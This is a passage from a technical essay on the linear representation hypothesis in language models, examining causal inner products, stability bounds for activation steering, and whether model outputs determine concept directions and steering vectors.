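If the other premises hold, the inverse covariance makes the d concepts orthogonal and gives the correct steering direction for each, whatever D is, because the off-diagonal entries of Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G are still zero. The undetermined diagonal entries of D set lengths, and through them the angles of any direction that mixes several concepts. In the four-word example, the inverse covariance sends (a, b) to (a − b, 5b − a), which also yields the correct steering directions. But the cosine between the gender direction and the step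 from "king" to "Queen" is 0.71 under this inner product and 0.89 under the one in the previous section. Both are causal inner products, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either cosine.

Assumption 3.3 matters much more. If "people" is again added to the vocabulary, with the vector (0, −2), all gender differences are still parallel, and so are all capitalisation differences, but the covariance matrix includes a fifth word. The formula then gives (3, −2), up to scale, as the vector for gender. Adding this vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 6, but it also raises the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 1, when they should not change. Adding the gender direction (1, 0) itself, scaled to have the same effect on "queen" against "king", would raise the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 3. The formula therefore reduces the off-target change but does not remove it,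 because the added word makes the two concepts correlated over the vocabulary.

### The test on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from the analogy set of Gladkova and colleagues. Four more relate pairs of languages, and the last contrasts common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". The leave-one-out test found shared directions for most concepts, but not for thing to part. A more likely reason than the small sample of 13 pairs is that a thing has many parts, so "seats" is not the counterpart of "bus" in the way that "queen" is the counterpart of "king". Country to capital passed the test with only 15 pairs. The formula still returns a vector for thing to part, because it can average any 13 differences, but the theorem does not apply to this concept.

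The second test computed the estimated causal inner product for every pair of concept directions, all scaled to length one. Most values were close to zero. The larger ones were mostly between related concepts, such as the ten about verbs and the four about languages. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish. The paper suggests this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

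The researchers were surprised that the Euclidean dot product performed almost as well as the causal inner product on LLaMA-2. However, under the Euclidean product the common-to-rare direction overlapped heavily with many separable concepts, and the causal product reduced these overlaps. On Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the Euclidean product failed to separate the concepts, while the causal one still worked. This may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for its input and output words. Given the symmetry argument, one would expect the two products to agree on some models and differ on others, since training does not determine the Euclidean angles.

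The paper also checks Assumption 3.3 itself. Over the 32,000 tokens, the dot products of the word vectors with the steering vectors for male to female and English to French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb endings were correlated. This check adds nothing to the second test, because when λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, the covariance between λ̄_W · γ and λ̄_Z · γ equals γ̄_W · Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, the inner product the researchers had already computed. The assumption concerns the true embedding representations, which they could not find independently.

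### How much near-orthogonality proves

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. That is about 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B. The main objection in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* is that two concept directions would therefore have a small inner product even if they had nothing to do with meaning.

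The essay adds that using the inverse covariance as the inner product makes the problem worse. This choice is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, or transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening makes the difference vectors of any two word pairs exactly orthogonal, provided that the pairs share no word and the word vectors are in general position. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, so the difference vectors only tend toward orthogonality. But when the essay repeated the later analysis of hierarchical concepts with categories of unrelated objects, and with an untrained matrix of random word vectors, its plots showed the same orthogonal pattern.

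Even the blocks in the second test arise partly because the pairs share words. For example, "accept" appears in both "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted". If the three words had independent random vectors of equal length, the two differences would still have a cosine of about one half, because both subtract the vector for "accept".

The objection undermines the inference from orthogonality to semantic structure, but it does not affect the leave-one-out test. Random directions are nearly orthogonal, so a difference vector is unlikely to align with the average of the others by chance, and the 100,000 random word pairs did not show such alignment. The orthogonality supports the steering guarantee whatever its cause: if λ̄_W · γ̄_Z is close to zero by default, adding λ̄_W has little effect on Z within its pairs. However, less of that orthogonality is due to the causal inner product.

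### The reply for hierarchical concepts

The essay also reported that the vectors for sadness and joy looked orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposing directions. In a reply on LessWrong, Kiho Park wrote that the plot did not use an estimate of the joy vector. When both vectors were estimated from the essay's word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the spread expected of random directions. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added them.

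The revised tests concern pairs of categories in which one contains the other. Theorem 8 in the 2024 paper by Park and colleagues states that if every mammal is an animal and both categories have vector representations in that paper's sense, the vector for animal is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for mammal and animal. The researchers used whitened Gemma-2B word vectors to estimate vectors for 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosines that should be zero were close to zero.

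They then ran three controls. Replacing the parent category with a random one moved the cosines far from zero. Shuffling the word vectors, so that each category contained arbitrary words, left the cosines near zero, which shows that the result can arise simply because the child's word list is a subset of the parent's. To remove that overlap, they estimated each category from an independently drawn random 70% of its words, so that the child's list was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the original vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

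Lee and colleagues regard the random-parent control as largely trivial. In high dimensions, the dot product of the child's vector c and the random parent's vector r is close to zero, so (c − r) · r is close to −r · r, which cannot be zero. If c and r have equal length, the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71. The control would give this result for any unrelated vectors, so it cannot distinguish semantic structure from chance.

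This rejoinder does not undermine the split-sample control. When the vectors are shuffled, a parent's vector separates only the words used to fit it, so it fails on the rest of the child's list, whereas with the original vectors it also separates words not used in the fit. That is good evidence that categories have directions, though it supports the orthogonality only indirectly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a middle position. It finds the hierarchical geometry real and robust, but derives it from how often words appear near one another, without requiring exactly orthogonal concept directions.

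Park and colleagues also measured the effect of steering. They added the vector for a contrast between two categories and recorded the change in log-odds for pairs of words drawn from those categories, and for pairs drawn from two narrower categories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Narrower contrast | Change in its log-odds |
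|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average off-target change is small compared with the intended one, but individual pairs shift by large amounts in both directions. A shift of 1.22 multiplies the odds between two words by 3.4. Under Theorem 2.5, the off-target odds should stay constant for every pair, but on this measure the vectors keep them roughly constant only on average.

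### What survives if the inner product is wrong

The intervention theorem does not use an inner product on either space. Its proof uses only products of an embedding with a word-vector difference, such as λ̄_W · γ̄_Z, and none of the coordinate changes described above changes these products. The same is true of the measurement theorem and Lemma 2.4. If the estimated causal inner product is wrong, all three results still hold, but Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W may not be the vector they describe.

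Even with the wrong inner product, adding Mγ̄_W raises the log-odds of the target in every counterfactual pair and every context, provided that γ̄_W is exact, because (Mγ̄_W) · γ̄_W is positive for any inner product. This includes the Euclidean product, where the steering vector is γ̄_W. A successful change in the target concept is therefore no evidence that the inner product is right. The choice shows up only in the off-target log-odds, which change by a positive multiple of c (Mγ̄_W) · γ̄_Z when the edit has strength c.

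Anyone with the word vectors can compute v · γ̄_Z for each concept Z that steering should leave unchanged, without Assumption 3.3 or a choice of D. If any of these values is not zero, one can drop the covariance formula and directly solve v · γ̄_Z = 0 for every such Z, together with v · γ̄_W = 1. A solution exists whenever γ̄_W lies outside the span of the γ̄_Z vectors. If there are many solutions, choosing one again requires an inner product or some other measure of total change.

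## What remains of the theorem when directions hold only approximately

The intervention theorem assumes that all counterfactual differences for a concept lie on one ray, so that γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = αγ̄_W with α > 0 for every pair. Real word vectors satisfy this only approximately, and theories of how linear structure arises do not guarantee exact rays either. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified training problem that the cosine between two counterfactual differences for the same concept tends to 1 as training continues forever, but this does not guarantee any particular degree of alignment after finite training.

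If a theorem's premise is only approximately true, its conclusion may not be even approximately true. For example, two parallel lines in a plane never meet, but two nearly parallel lines do. Applying the intervention theorem to a real model therefore requires a stability result, a second theorem that assumes the premise holds up to some error and bounds the error in the conclusion. This first requires a definition of "approximately", and the literature contains several.

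### Looser definitions of a concept direction

The simplest substitute for an exact direction is the average of the observed differences. For n counterfactual pairs, Park and colleagues compute

γ̃_W = (1/n) Σᵢ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

and rescale it to length one. This is an estimate and not a condition, since any list of pairs has an average. It does have one exact property at the last layer. Adding a vector v to the embedding changes the log-odds of the n pairs by v · γ̃_W on average. A steering vector orthogonal to the average difference for an off-target concept therefore preserves that concept's log-odds on average over the list, whether or not the pairs share a direction. But it may still raise the log-odds of one pair by 3 and lower those of another by 3.

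The abstraction score, which neuroscientists call the parallelism score, measures how well two differences agree. Yang and colleagues define it for two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. Let u_red be the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and u_blue the same difference for blue shapes. The score for shape is the cosine

(u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖),

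where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Provided neither difference is zero, the score equals 1 exactly when both lie on one ray. The proof rescales both vectors to length one. The squared distance between them is then 2(1 − score), which is zero only if they coincide. A score of −1 does not qualify, because the step from circle to square would then point in opposite directions for the two colours.

The score compares class averages, so it can be 1 even when individual squares and circles overlap heavily. Any invertible change of coordinates preserves a score of 1, but it can change lower scores, just as it can change other angles between directions.

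Yang and colleagues connect the score to reading a concept. They take u_red, rescaled to length one, as a probe for shape and apply it to blue samples, with the threshold moved to the midpoint between the two blue classes. If the readings are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the error rate is approximately

Φ(−score × ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ‖u_blue‖ is 4σ, the error is 2.3% at a score of 1, 3.6% at 0.9 and 16% at 0.5. Reading thus degrades gently, but the formula does not cover what happens when someone adds the direction to a representation. The paper's experiments have the same limit. In Google's Gemma 4, replacing a nonlinear function in one block with the identity raised the score for all 18 bilingual concepts tested. Probes then transferred at least as well for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. Yang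 and colleagues expect steering vectors to benefit too, but this experiment measured probes.

Lee and colleagues put the tolerance in the loss of a predictor. For a fixed model, layer, feature f and dataset D, their condition is that some matrix W and vector b satisfy

E[ℓ(W emb(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε,

where emb(x) is the representation of x at that layer, ℓ is the chosen loss and E is the average over D. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ε = 0.05 means 95% accuracy. The definition leaves open which 5% of inputs fail. It also admits trivial cases, because if 95% of the texts have the same value of f, a predictor with W = 0 that always gives this value meets the condition.

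A separate clause covers changing the concept. Under it, the model uses the representation if a specified intervention "produces the corresponding counterfactual change in the model's output behavior". This clause has no tolerance, so ε limits only errors in reading the concept.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* imposes the stricter condition that a probe bᵢ must recover the value zᵢ of its feature to within ε on every input in a given set. This condition also concerns reading, but the paper further assumes that a representation h is a sum Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ, with one vector aⱼ per feature. Under that assumption, adding caⱼ to h changes the reading of feature i by c(bᵢ · aⱼ). The effect on other features therefore depends on the product of one feature's vector with another feature's probe, as in Lemma 2.4. The paper shows that the vectors aⱼ can be highly correlated as long as these cross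 products are small.

### A bound on the log-odds

For the softmax layer, a stability result takes two lines. Let v satisfy the lemma's conditions for the ideal directions, v · γ̄_W > 0 and v · γ̄_Z = 0. Take two words that differ in the off-target concept Z, and write the difference between their vectors as αγ̄_Z + e, where e is the deviation from the ideal direction. Adding cv to the embedding shifts their log-odds by

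c v · (αγ̄_Z + e) = c (v · e).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|c (v · e)| ≤ |c| ‖v‖ ‖e‖.

Like the exact theorem, this holds in every context and covers only the odds within the pair.

If "Queen" moves from (3, 1) to (3, 1.2) in the four-word example and the other words stay in place, the difference between "Queen" and "queen" becomes (1, 1.2). This is the ideal capitalisation direction (1, 1) plus an error of (0, 0.2). The gender vector (1, −1) has inner product −0.2 with this error, so the log-odds of "Queen" against "queen" fall by 0.2 per unit of steering. At c = 5 they have fallen by 1, and the odds are 0.37 of their original value. The bound allows a fall of up to 1.41, which occurs if an error of the same length points directly opposite the steering vector. The odds of "King" against "king" do not change,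 so the same edit now affects the two capitalisation pairs differently.

An edit of five units is strong, since it multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by about 22,000. Both shifts are proportional to c, so their ratio stays fixed. The log-odds of "Queen" against "queen" fall by 0.1 for every unit that those of "queen" against "king" rise. This ratio is often more informative than the bound because it does not depend on the strength, the scaling of v or the coordinates.

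Errors affect the two halves of the intervention theorem differently. The off-target odds vary with c whenever v · e is not zero, and they drift without limit as c grows. The target odds still increase with c if the error is small enough. If a target pair differs by αγ̄_W + e, its log-odds rise with c whenever α(v · γ̄_W) exceeds ‖v‖ ‖e‖. In the example, the difference between "Queen" and "King" becomes (2, 0.2), and their log-odds rise by 1.8 per unit instead of 2. For the target odds to increase, v only has to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with every target difference. Since (1, −1) is 45 degrees from the gender direction, a gender difference can tilt by any angle below 45 degrees without reversing the effect.

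The length of v matters as much as the length of e. If two concept directions nearly coincide, a vector that changes one concept and preserves the other has to be long. Suppose the ideal capitalisation direction were (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1). The vector that preserves capitalisation and has inner product 1 with the gender direction (1, 0) would be (1, −10). An error of (0, 0.2) in a capitalisation pair would then shift its log-odds by 2 per unit, as much as the edit shifts "queen" against "king". The exact theory requires only that the two directions differ, but when directions are approximate, the angle between them determines how much an error is amplified.

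The bound is useful only for unlisted pairs, because the word vectors give the exact shift for listed ones. Even then, it helps only if there is reason to believe that the unlisted pairs' errors are no larger than those of the listed pairs.

### What a high cosine leaves over

Researchers usually report how well directions agree as a cosine, which can be misleading when it is close to 1. If a difference of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with its ideal direction, its component orthogonal to that direction has length √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The table gives this component for several cosines. The values in the last column are for a v of length 1 and an error that points in the worst direction.

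| Cosine with the ideal direction | Length of the orthogonal component | Strength c at which the off-target odds could double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 4.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 15.5 |

Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires bringing the cosine about a hundred times closer to 1.

The meaning of a reported cosine also depends on which vectors it compares. The abstraction score compares two differences with each other, not with an ideal direction. If both have the same length and their cosine is 0.9, each is only 13 degrees from their average, and its component orthogonal to the average is about 0.22 of its length. In the terms of Yang and colleagues, each difference is a part common to both colours plus or minus an interaction between shape and colour. At a score of 0.9, the interaction is 23% as long as the common part.

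The worst case also requires the error to line up with the steering vector. If the cosine between them were 0.016, which is typical of random directions in LLaMA-2 7B, the 0.44 would shrink to less than 0.01. Real errors may not behave like random ones. In the 2024 experiments on noun categories described above, the shifts in individual off-target pairs had a standard deviation of about a quarter of the intended shift for plant to animal, and about a twelfth for scientist to contestant. Words from two categories differ in many ways besides the category, so their errors should be larger than those between true counterfactual pairs.

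An alternative to bounding the worst case is to minimise the average. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage as

E[(f · (x − h))²],

where h is the original representation, x is the edited one, and the average runs over the directions f of all non-target features. The method looks for the x that minimises this quantity while keeping a fixed length and a prescribed alignment with the target. A small average limits how many features can change a lot. By Markov's inequality, if the damage is 0.01, at most 4% of the features can shift by more than 0.5. It does not identify which ones, and the shifts are changes in readings of the representation, which need not match changes in the output.

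### When concepts outnumber dimensions

When there are more independent concepts than dimensions, the lemma's orthogonality conditions cannot all hold, so some error is unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) concludes from a similar argument that irregular steering results cannot be explained by badly computed vectors alone.

How large this unavoidable error is can be worked out for the softmax layer. Take m concepts with exact directions, and scale each steering vector so that it raises its own concept's log-odds by 1. Arrange the shifts in an m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in concept j when one steers concept i. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to m. Every entry is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, so the matrix has rank at most d. For any such matrix, the square of the diagonal sum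 is at most d times the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries therefore add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the other m(m − 1) entries gives

average squared off-target shift ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

With d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, the square root of this average is at least 0.015, so raising one concept by a full unit must typically shift another by about 1.5% of a unit. That is small for a single concept, but the squared shifts of all the other concepts add up to at least 23 on average, compared with 1 for the target.

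*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves its lower bound using a related fact about low-rank matrices. It also proves that interference can be kept small. If at most k of m features are active in any input, a dimension of order k² log m is enough for linear probes to read every feature to within a fixed tolerance. So the counting argument rules out perfect control, but on its own it implies only small errors per concept, which don't account for steering vectors that push their own target the wrong way.

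### A steering theorem that assumes an exact probe

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove a steering theorem for models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The target is a physical quantity ψ, such as the height of a mug after the robot has carried out a short sequence of actions u. The paper describes each sequence by its signature S(u), a list of numbers obtained by integrating the actions over time, and assumes that the model chooses u with probability

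π(u) ∝ μ(u) exp(λ · S(u)).

This has the same form as the softmax, with action sequences in place of words and a fixed weight μ(u) for each sequence. Here λ is the model's representation of the current state.

Theorem 5.3 assumes an exact linear probe, meaning a vector λ_ψ with ψ(u) = λ_ψ · S(u) for every sequence u. Unlike the concept directions above, λ_ψ may depend on the current state. Under this assumption, adding larger multiples of λ_ψ to λ never decreases the expected value of ψ. Adding cλ_ψ multiplies the weight of each sequence by exp(cψ(u)), which moves probability towards sequences with a higher ψ. The expected value increases with c at a rate equal to the variance of ψ under the current policy, which cannot be negative. The theorem covers only the target ψ and does not limit side effects.

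A simulation with 671 candidate sequences and an exact probe matched the theorem. The robot's expected sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 at strength 4 and 0.255 at strength 8, then levelled off at 0.688 as the policy concentrated on the most extreme sequences.

Jeong and colleagues also prove, under technical conditions on the robot's dynamics, that for any ε > 0 some representation of sufficiently high dimension has linear probes with error below ε. The proof constructs such a representation but does not show that a trained model learns it. They treat the exact probe as an idealised limit and leave steering guarantees under nonzero probe error to future work.

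The theorem itself gives a modest guarantee of this kind. If all the other premises hold but the probe's prediction λ_ψ · S(u) can differ from ψ(u) by up to ε, the theorem's argument still applies to the prediction, so the expected prediction never decreases as steering strength increases. The expected value of ψ stays within ε of the expected prediction, so raising the strength can lower the expected ψ by at most 2ε. Unlike the bound on off-target log-odds, this bound does not grow with c. However, strict monotonicity can fail because the expected ψ now increases at a rate equal to the covariance between ψ and the prediction, which is certain to be non-negative only while the prediction's standard deviation is at least ε. Strong steering reduces that standard deviation by concentrating the policy on a few sequences.

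Experiments on a trained model, OpenVLA-OFT, show that steering can fail when the theorem's other premises do not hold. The theorem does not apply to this model because a small nonlinear network turns its last-layer vectors into actions. Linear probes for the current heights of two mugs explained about 96% of the variance on held-out episodes. But increasing the steering strength from −8 to 8 along these probes' directions lowered each mug's later height by about 2 mm instead of raising it. Jeong and colleagues then computed a direction from the derivative of the model's action network and a probe that takes the planned actions into account. Steering along that direction raised the mugs by 12.9 and 11.2 mm. Across seven physical quantities, this method had a consistently increasing effect in 138 of 140 test states.

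In language models too, a concept can be readable from the representations even when steering fails to change it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that are present in a model's representations but not aligned with its output, and steering them had no effect. The definition of Lee and colleagues allows this outcome even when ε is small.

The appendix to *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control of language models and agents, develops a theory for vectors added at intermediate layers, where the curvature of the later layers is another source of error. Every approximation result has an explicit error term or assumption, including a bound on how the linear approximation worsens as steering strength increases. These results are local, and the appendix does not assume that every behaviour has a linear representation or that a single vector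 is the best way to control a behaviour.

### Is approximate linearity enough in practice?

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering does not need perfect linearity, only places in the network where adding a vector has predictable effects. They consider approximate linear structure "sufficiently stable and widespread" for reliable control. This may be right as a summary of experience, but using it as a premise for a guarantee would assume what the guarantee has to prove.

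At the last layer, the stability results support this view for the target concept. Differences can deviate considerably from a common direction, and steering will still push every pair the right way. For off-target concepts, whether the approximation is good enough depends on the strength of the edit and on how much drift is acceptable. In the example with "Queen" at (3, 1.2), "king" is about seven times as likely as "queen" at the embedding (−1, 0). Making "queen" likelier than "king" requires a strength above 1, but at strength 1 the odds of "Queen" against "queen" have already fallen by 18%. If a user can accept a drop of at most 10%, no multiple of the steering vector meets both requirements, even though the word vector has moved by only 0.2.

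Measurements at intermediate layers fit the same pattern, although the last-layer bound does not apply there. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the individual activation differences had a higher cosine with the steering vector. We would expect this if the differences play the same role as at the last layer, because fewer of them make an obtuse angle with the vector when the cosines are higher.

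The thesis also computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. This too is unsurprising if a successful vector only needs to form an acute angle with most of the target differences, because many vectors do. But vectors that change the target equally well can have very different effects on other concepts, and the thesis measured success only by the target behaviour.

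## Whether a model's outputs determine its concept directions

If several vectors steer a model equally well, its behaviour may not show which of them, if any, represents the concept. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observable data determine it, up to a stated class of transformations. For a language model, the observable data are the probabilities it assigns to the next word in every context. One can then ask whether all models with the same outputs have a direction for a concept if one of them does, and whether a steering vector that works is the only one that does.

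### Models with identical outputs

The coordinate changes described earlier alter a model's vectors but not its probabilities. In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved a converse. It requires a diversity condition with two parts: the embeddings λ(x) of all contexts must span the d-dimensional space, and so must the word-vector differences γ(y) − γ(y₀), where y₀ is a fixed reference word. Suppose one model meets this condition, and a second model with d-dimensional vectors λ′ and γ′ gives the same probabilities in every context. Then some invertible matrix A satisfies

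λ(x) = Aλ′(x) and γ(y) − γ(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(γ′(y) − γ′(y₀)).

To prove this, we choose d words whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent. These differences are the columns of a matrix L, and we define L′ from the same words in the second model. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds, so Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x) in every context. Since L is invertible, λ(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀλ′(x). The embeddings λ(x) span the space, so the matrix A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ must be invertible.

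Every last-layer steering vector in one model has a counterpart in the other that changes every probability in the same way. Adding v to λ(x) is equivalent to adding A⁻¹v to λ′(x), because A(λ′(x) + A⁻¹v) = λ(x) + v. The angles between vectors can still differ between the models.

Without diversity, two models with the same outputs can differ in other ways. If each word vector in the four-word example has a third coordinate of 0, the third coordinate of the embedding never affects a probability. One model could set it to zero and another could use it to store the length of the text, so a linear probe could read text length from only one of them. Two differences between context embeddings could also be parallel in the first model but not in the second.

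*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such models, including pairs with different numbers of dimensions. Let F be the span of the embeddings and G the span of the word-vector differences. Let M be the projection of G onto F, and N the projection of F onto G. The model's probabilities depend only on the part of each embedding in M and the part of each word difference in N. Two models have the same outputs exactly when invertible linear maps compatible with the inner product relate these parts of one model to those of the other. Components outside M and N can differ arbitrarily. In the example, M and N are both the plane of the first two coordinates.

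### Why a linear property holds in all models or in none

The property that Marconato and colleagues study most closely concerns a text s followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if the embedding of the combined text is an affine function of the embedding of s alone:

λ(s, q) = Bλ(s) + b,

where the matrix B and the vector b depend on the question but not on the text. If this holds, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are an affine function of λ(s), so a linear probe on the original text can predict the model's answer. The full definition requires the equation only within a chosen subspace of relevant word differences.

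Under the diversity condition, the all-or-none theorem for models of equal dimension takes one substitution. If λ = Aλ′, the equation becomes

λ′(s, q) = A⁻¹BAλ′(s) + A⁻¹b,

so the second model has the property too, with a different matrix. The argument also works in reverse, so if one model lacks the property, the other must lack it.

Without diversity, the theorem requires the property to involve only the components in M and N. This excludes cases where the answer to the question depends on a part of λ(s) that has no effect on the word directly following s. Another model with the same outputs could distort that part and lose the linear relation. Marconato and colleagues also define a version of steering in which an edit changes the most likely answer to one question without changing the answers to others. They give conditions under which this kind of steering follows from the property.

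The intervention theorem assumes parallel word differences, which also correspond to a property of the outputs. Two differences are parallel within N exactly when the log-odds of the two word pairs are proportional, with the same factor in every context. Outside N, the differences may point in unrelated directions. But researchers often see parallel differences in two-dimensional plots of whole vectors that keep the directions of greatest variance. Large distortions outside M and N would dominate these plots, so Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions in trained models are small, either because the models happen to satisfy diversity or because training favours small distortions.

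The theorem leaves open whether a property holds in all equivalent models or in none, so it cannot explain why linear structure exists. It also requires the models to share a vocabulary and have exactly the same outputs. Perfect training on the same data would produce identical outputs only if both models could represent the true distribution of text. A softmax gives every word a positive probability, so a model that uses one cannot exactly match data in which some continuations never occur.

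### When outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained models almost never have identical outputs, and nearly identical outputs do not guarantee linearly related embeddings. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct, for any ε > 0, two models whose average KL divergence is below ε but whose embeddings are not related by any linear map.

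The construction gives every word vector the same length ρ and places each context's embedding closest in angle to the vector of its most likely word. The second model uses the same word vectors but assigns them to different words. It repositions each context's embedding to keep the same length and the same angle to the vector now assigned to that context's most likely word. As ρ grows, both models put almost all probability on the same word in each context, so the divergence tends to zero. The context embeddings do not depend on ρ, so the difference between the two models' embeddings does not shrink.

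In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear functions of each other, never exceeded 0.001. A corollary is that if every input in a training dataset has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have embeddings that are not linearly related.

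This is a serious problem for steering because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable words, while steering is meant to make some of them probable. Two models can have nearly identical output distributions before an edit but differ afterward in which words replace the most likely one.

The researchers observed a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings, trained on the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one training run, and between those for automobiles and horses in another. Moving a truck's embedding away from the automobiles would therefore take it towards ships in one model and horses in the other. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs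 were not nearly equal even though they performed similarly.

Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, it rescales the log-probabilities by how much the label's log-odds against a reference label vary between inputs, and measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies. A second comparison does the same with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. The distance is the largest discrepancy, including two small terms that make it a proper metric. If certain matrices are invertible and the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε.

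The dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when ε < 1/(2d). For a model with 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012. For the two-dimensional image classifiers, the limit is 0.25, but the measured distance was about 1.55. On a simple synthetic task, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations, so training may produce more agreement than the theorem guarantees.

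A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), gives a simpler condition based on the scores λ(x) · γ(y) that enter the softmax. After each model's word vectors are shifted to average zero, the squared logit distance is the sum of squared differences between the two models' scores, averaged over inputs. When this distance is small relative to the variation in the scores, the mean canonical correlation between the models' embeddings must be close to 1.

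A small KL divergence between two models does not by itself make the logit distance between them small. But if both models give every word at least some probability τ in every context, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. A similar but weaker bound holds if only one model meets this condition. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, τ cannot exceed 1/32,000, so the factor is at least about 14 million. The stronger bound therefore guarantees a squared distance of at most 1 only if the divergence is below about 0.00000007.

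This result matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The student is usually trained to minimize KL divergence from the teacher, and it may reach a low divergence but still lack the teacher's concept directions. On SUB, an image dataset with labelled attributes, Nielsen and colleagues found that a student trained with KL divergence did not keep the attributes linearly separable, while one trained to match the teacher's scores preserved them much better.

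### Whether one model's behaviour determines one steering vector

At the last layer of a model that satisfies diversity, a steering vector's effect on all the output probabilities determines the vector. Two vectors v and v′ change every probability in the same way only if (v − v′) · (γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = 0 for every word y. Under diversity, the differences γ(y) − γ(y₀) span the space, so v must equal v′.

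Testing only one concept gives much less information, because even orthogonal vectors can pass the test equally well. In the original four-word example, the orthogonal vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1) each raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 per unit, but only (1, 1) changes the log-odds of "King" against "king".

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that every steering vector applied at an intermediate layer has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it. They call two vectors equivalent if, for every prompt and strength, adding either one gives the same output scores.

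Their main argument approximates the remaining layers by a linear map. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the representation h. Adding αv changes the scores by approximately αJv. The null space of J consists of the vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same approximate effect.

The algebra is correct, but the argument needs a nonzero v₀ in the null space of the Jacobian J, and the stated assumptions do not guarantee that one exists. They require only that J has rank at least 1. With about 50,000 words and 4,000 dimensions, J can have rank 4,000, in which case its null space contains only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that outputs are sensitive to relatively few directions, but their measure of effective rank ignores directions whose effect is small compared with the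 largest, even if it is not zero. J also varies with the prompt, so a single v₀ leaves all outputs unchanged only if it lies in the null space for every prompt.

Some changes to a model's internal vectors leave its output exactly the same. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before each layer uses it, so adding the same number to every coordinate never changes the output. These changes span only one dimension, and the two models in the experiments, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, do not subtract the mean.

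Venkatesh and Kurapath also use the symmetry under coordinate changes, which replaces v with Av and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. Because the weights change, this compares different models, and they acknowledge that nobody can make such an edit to a model with fixed weights.

### What the perturbation experiments measured

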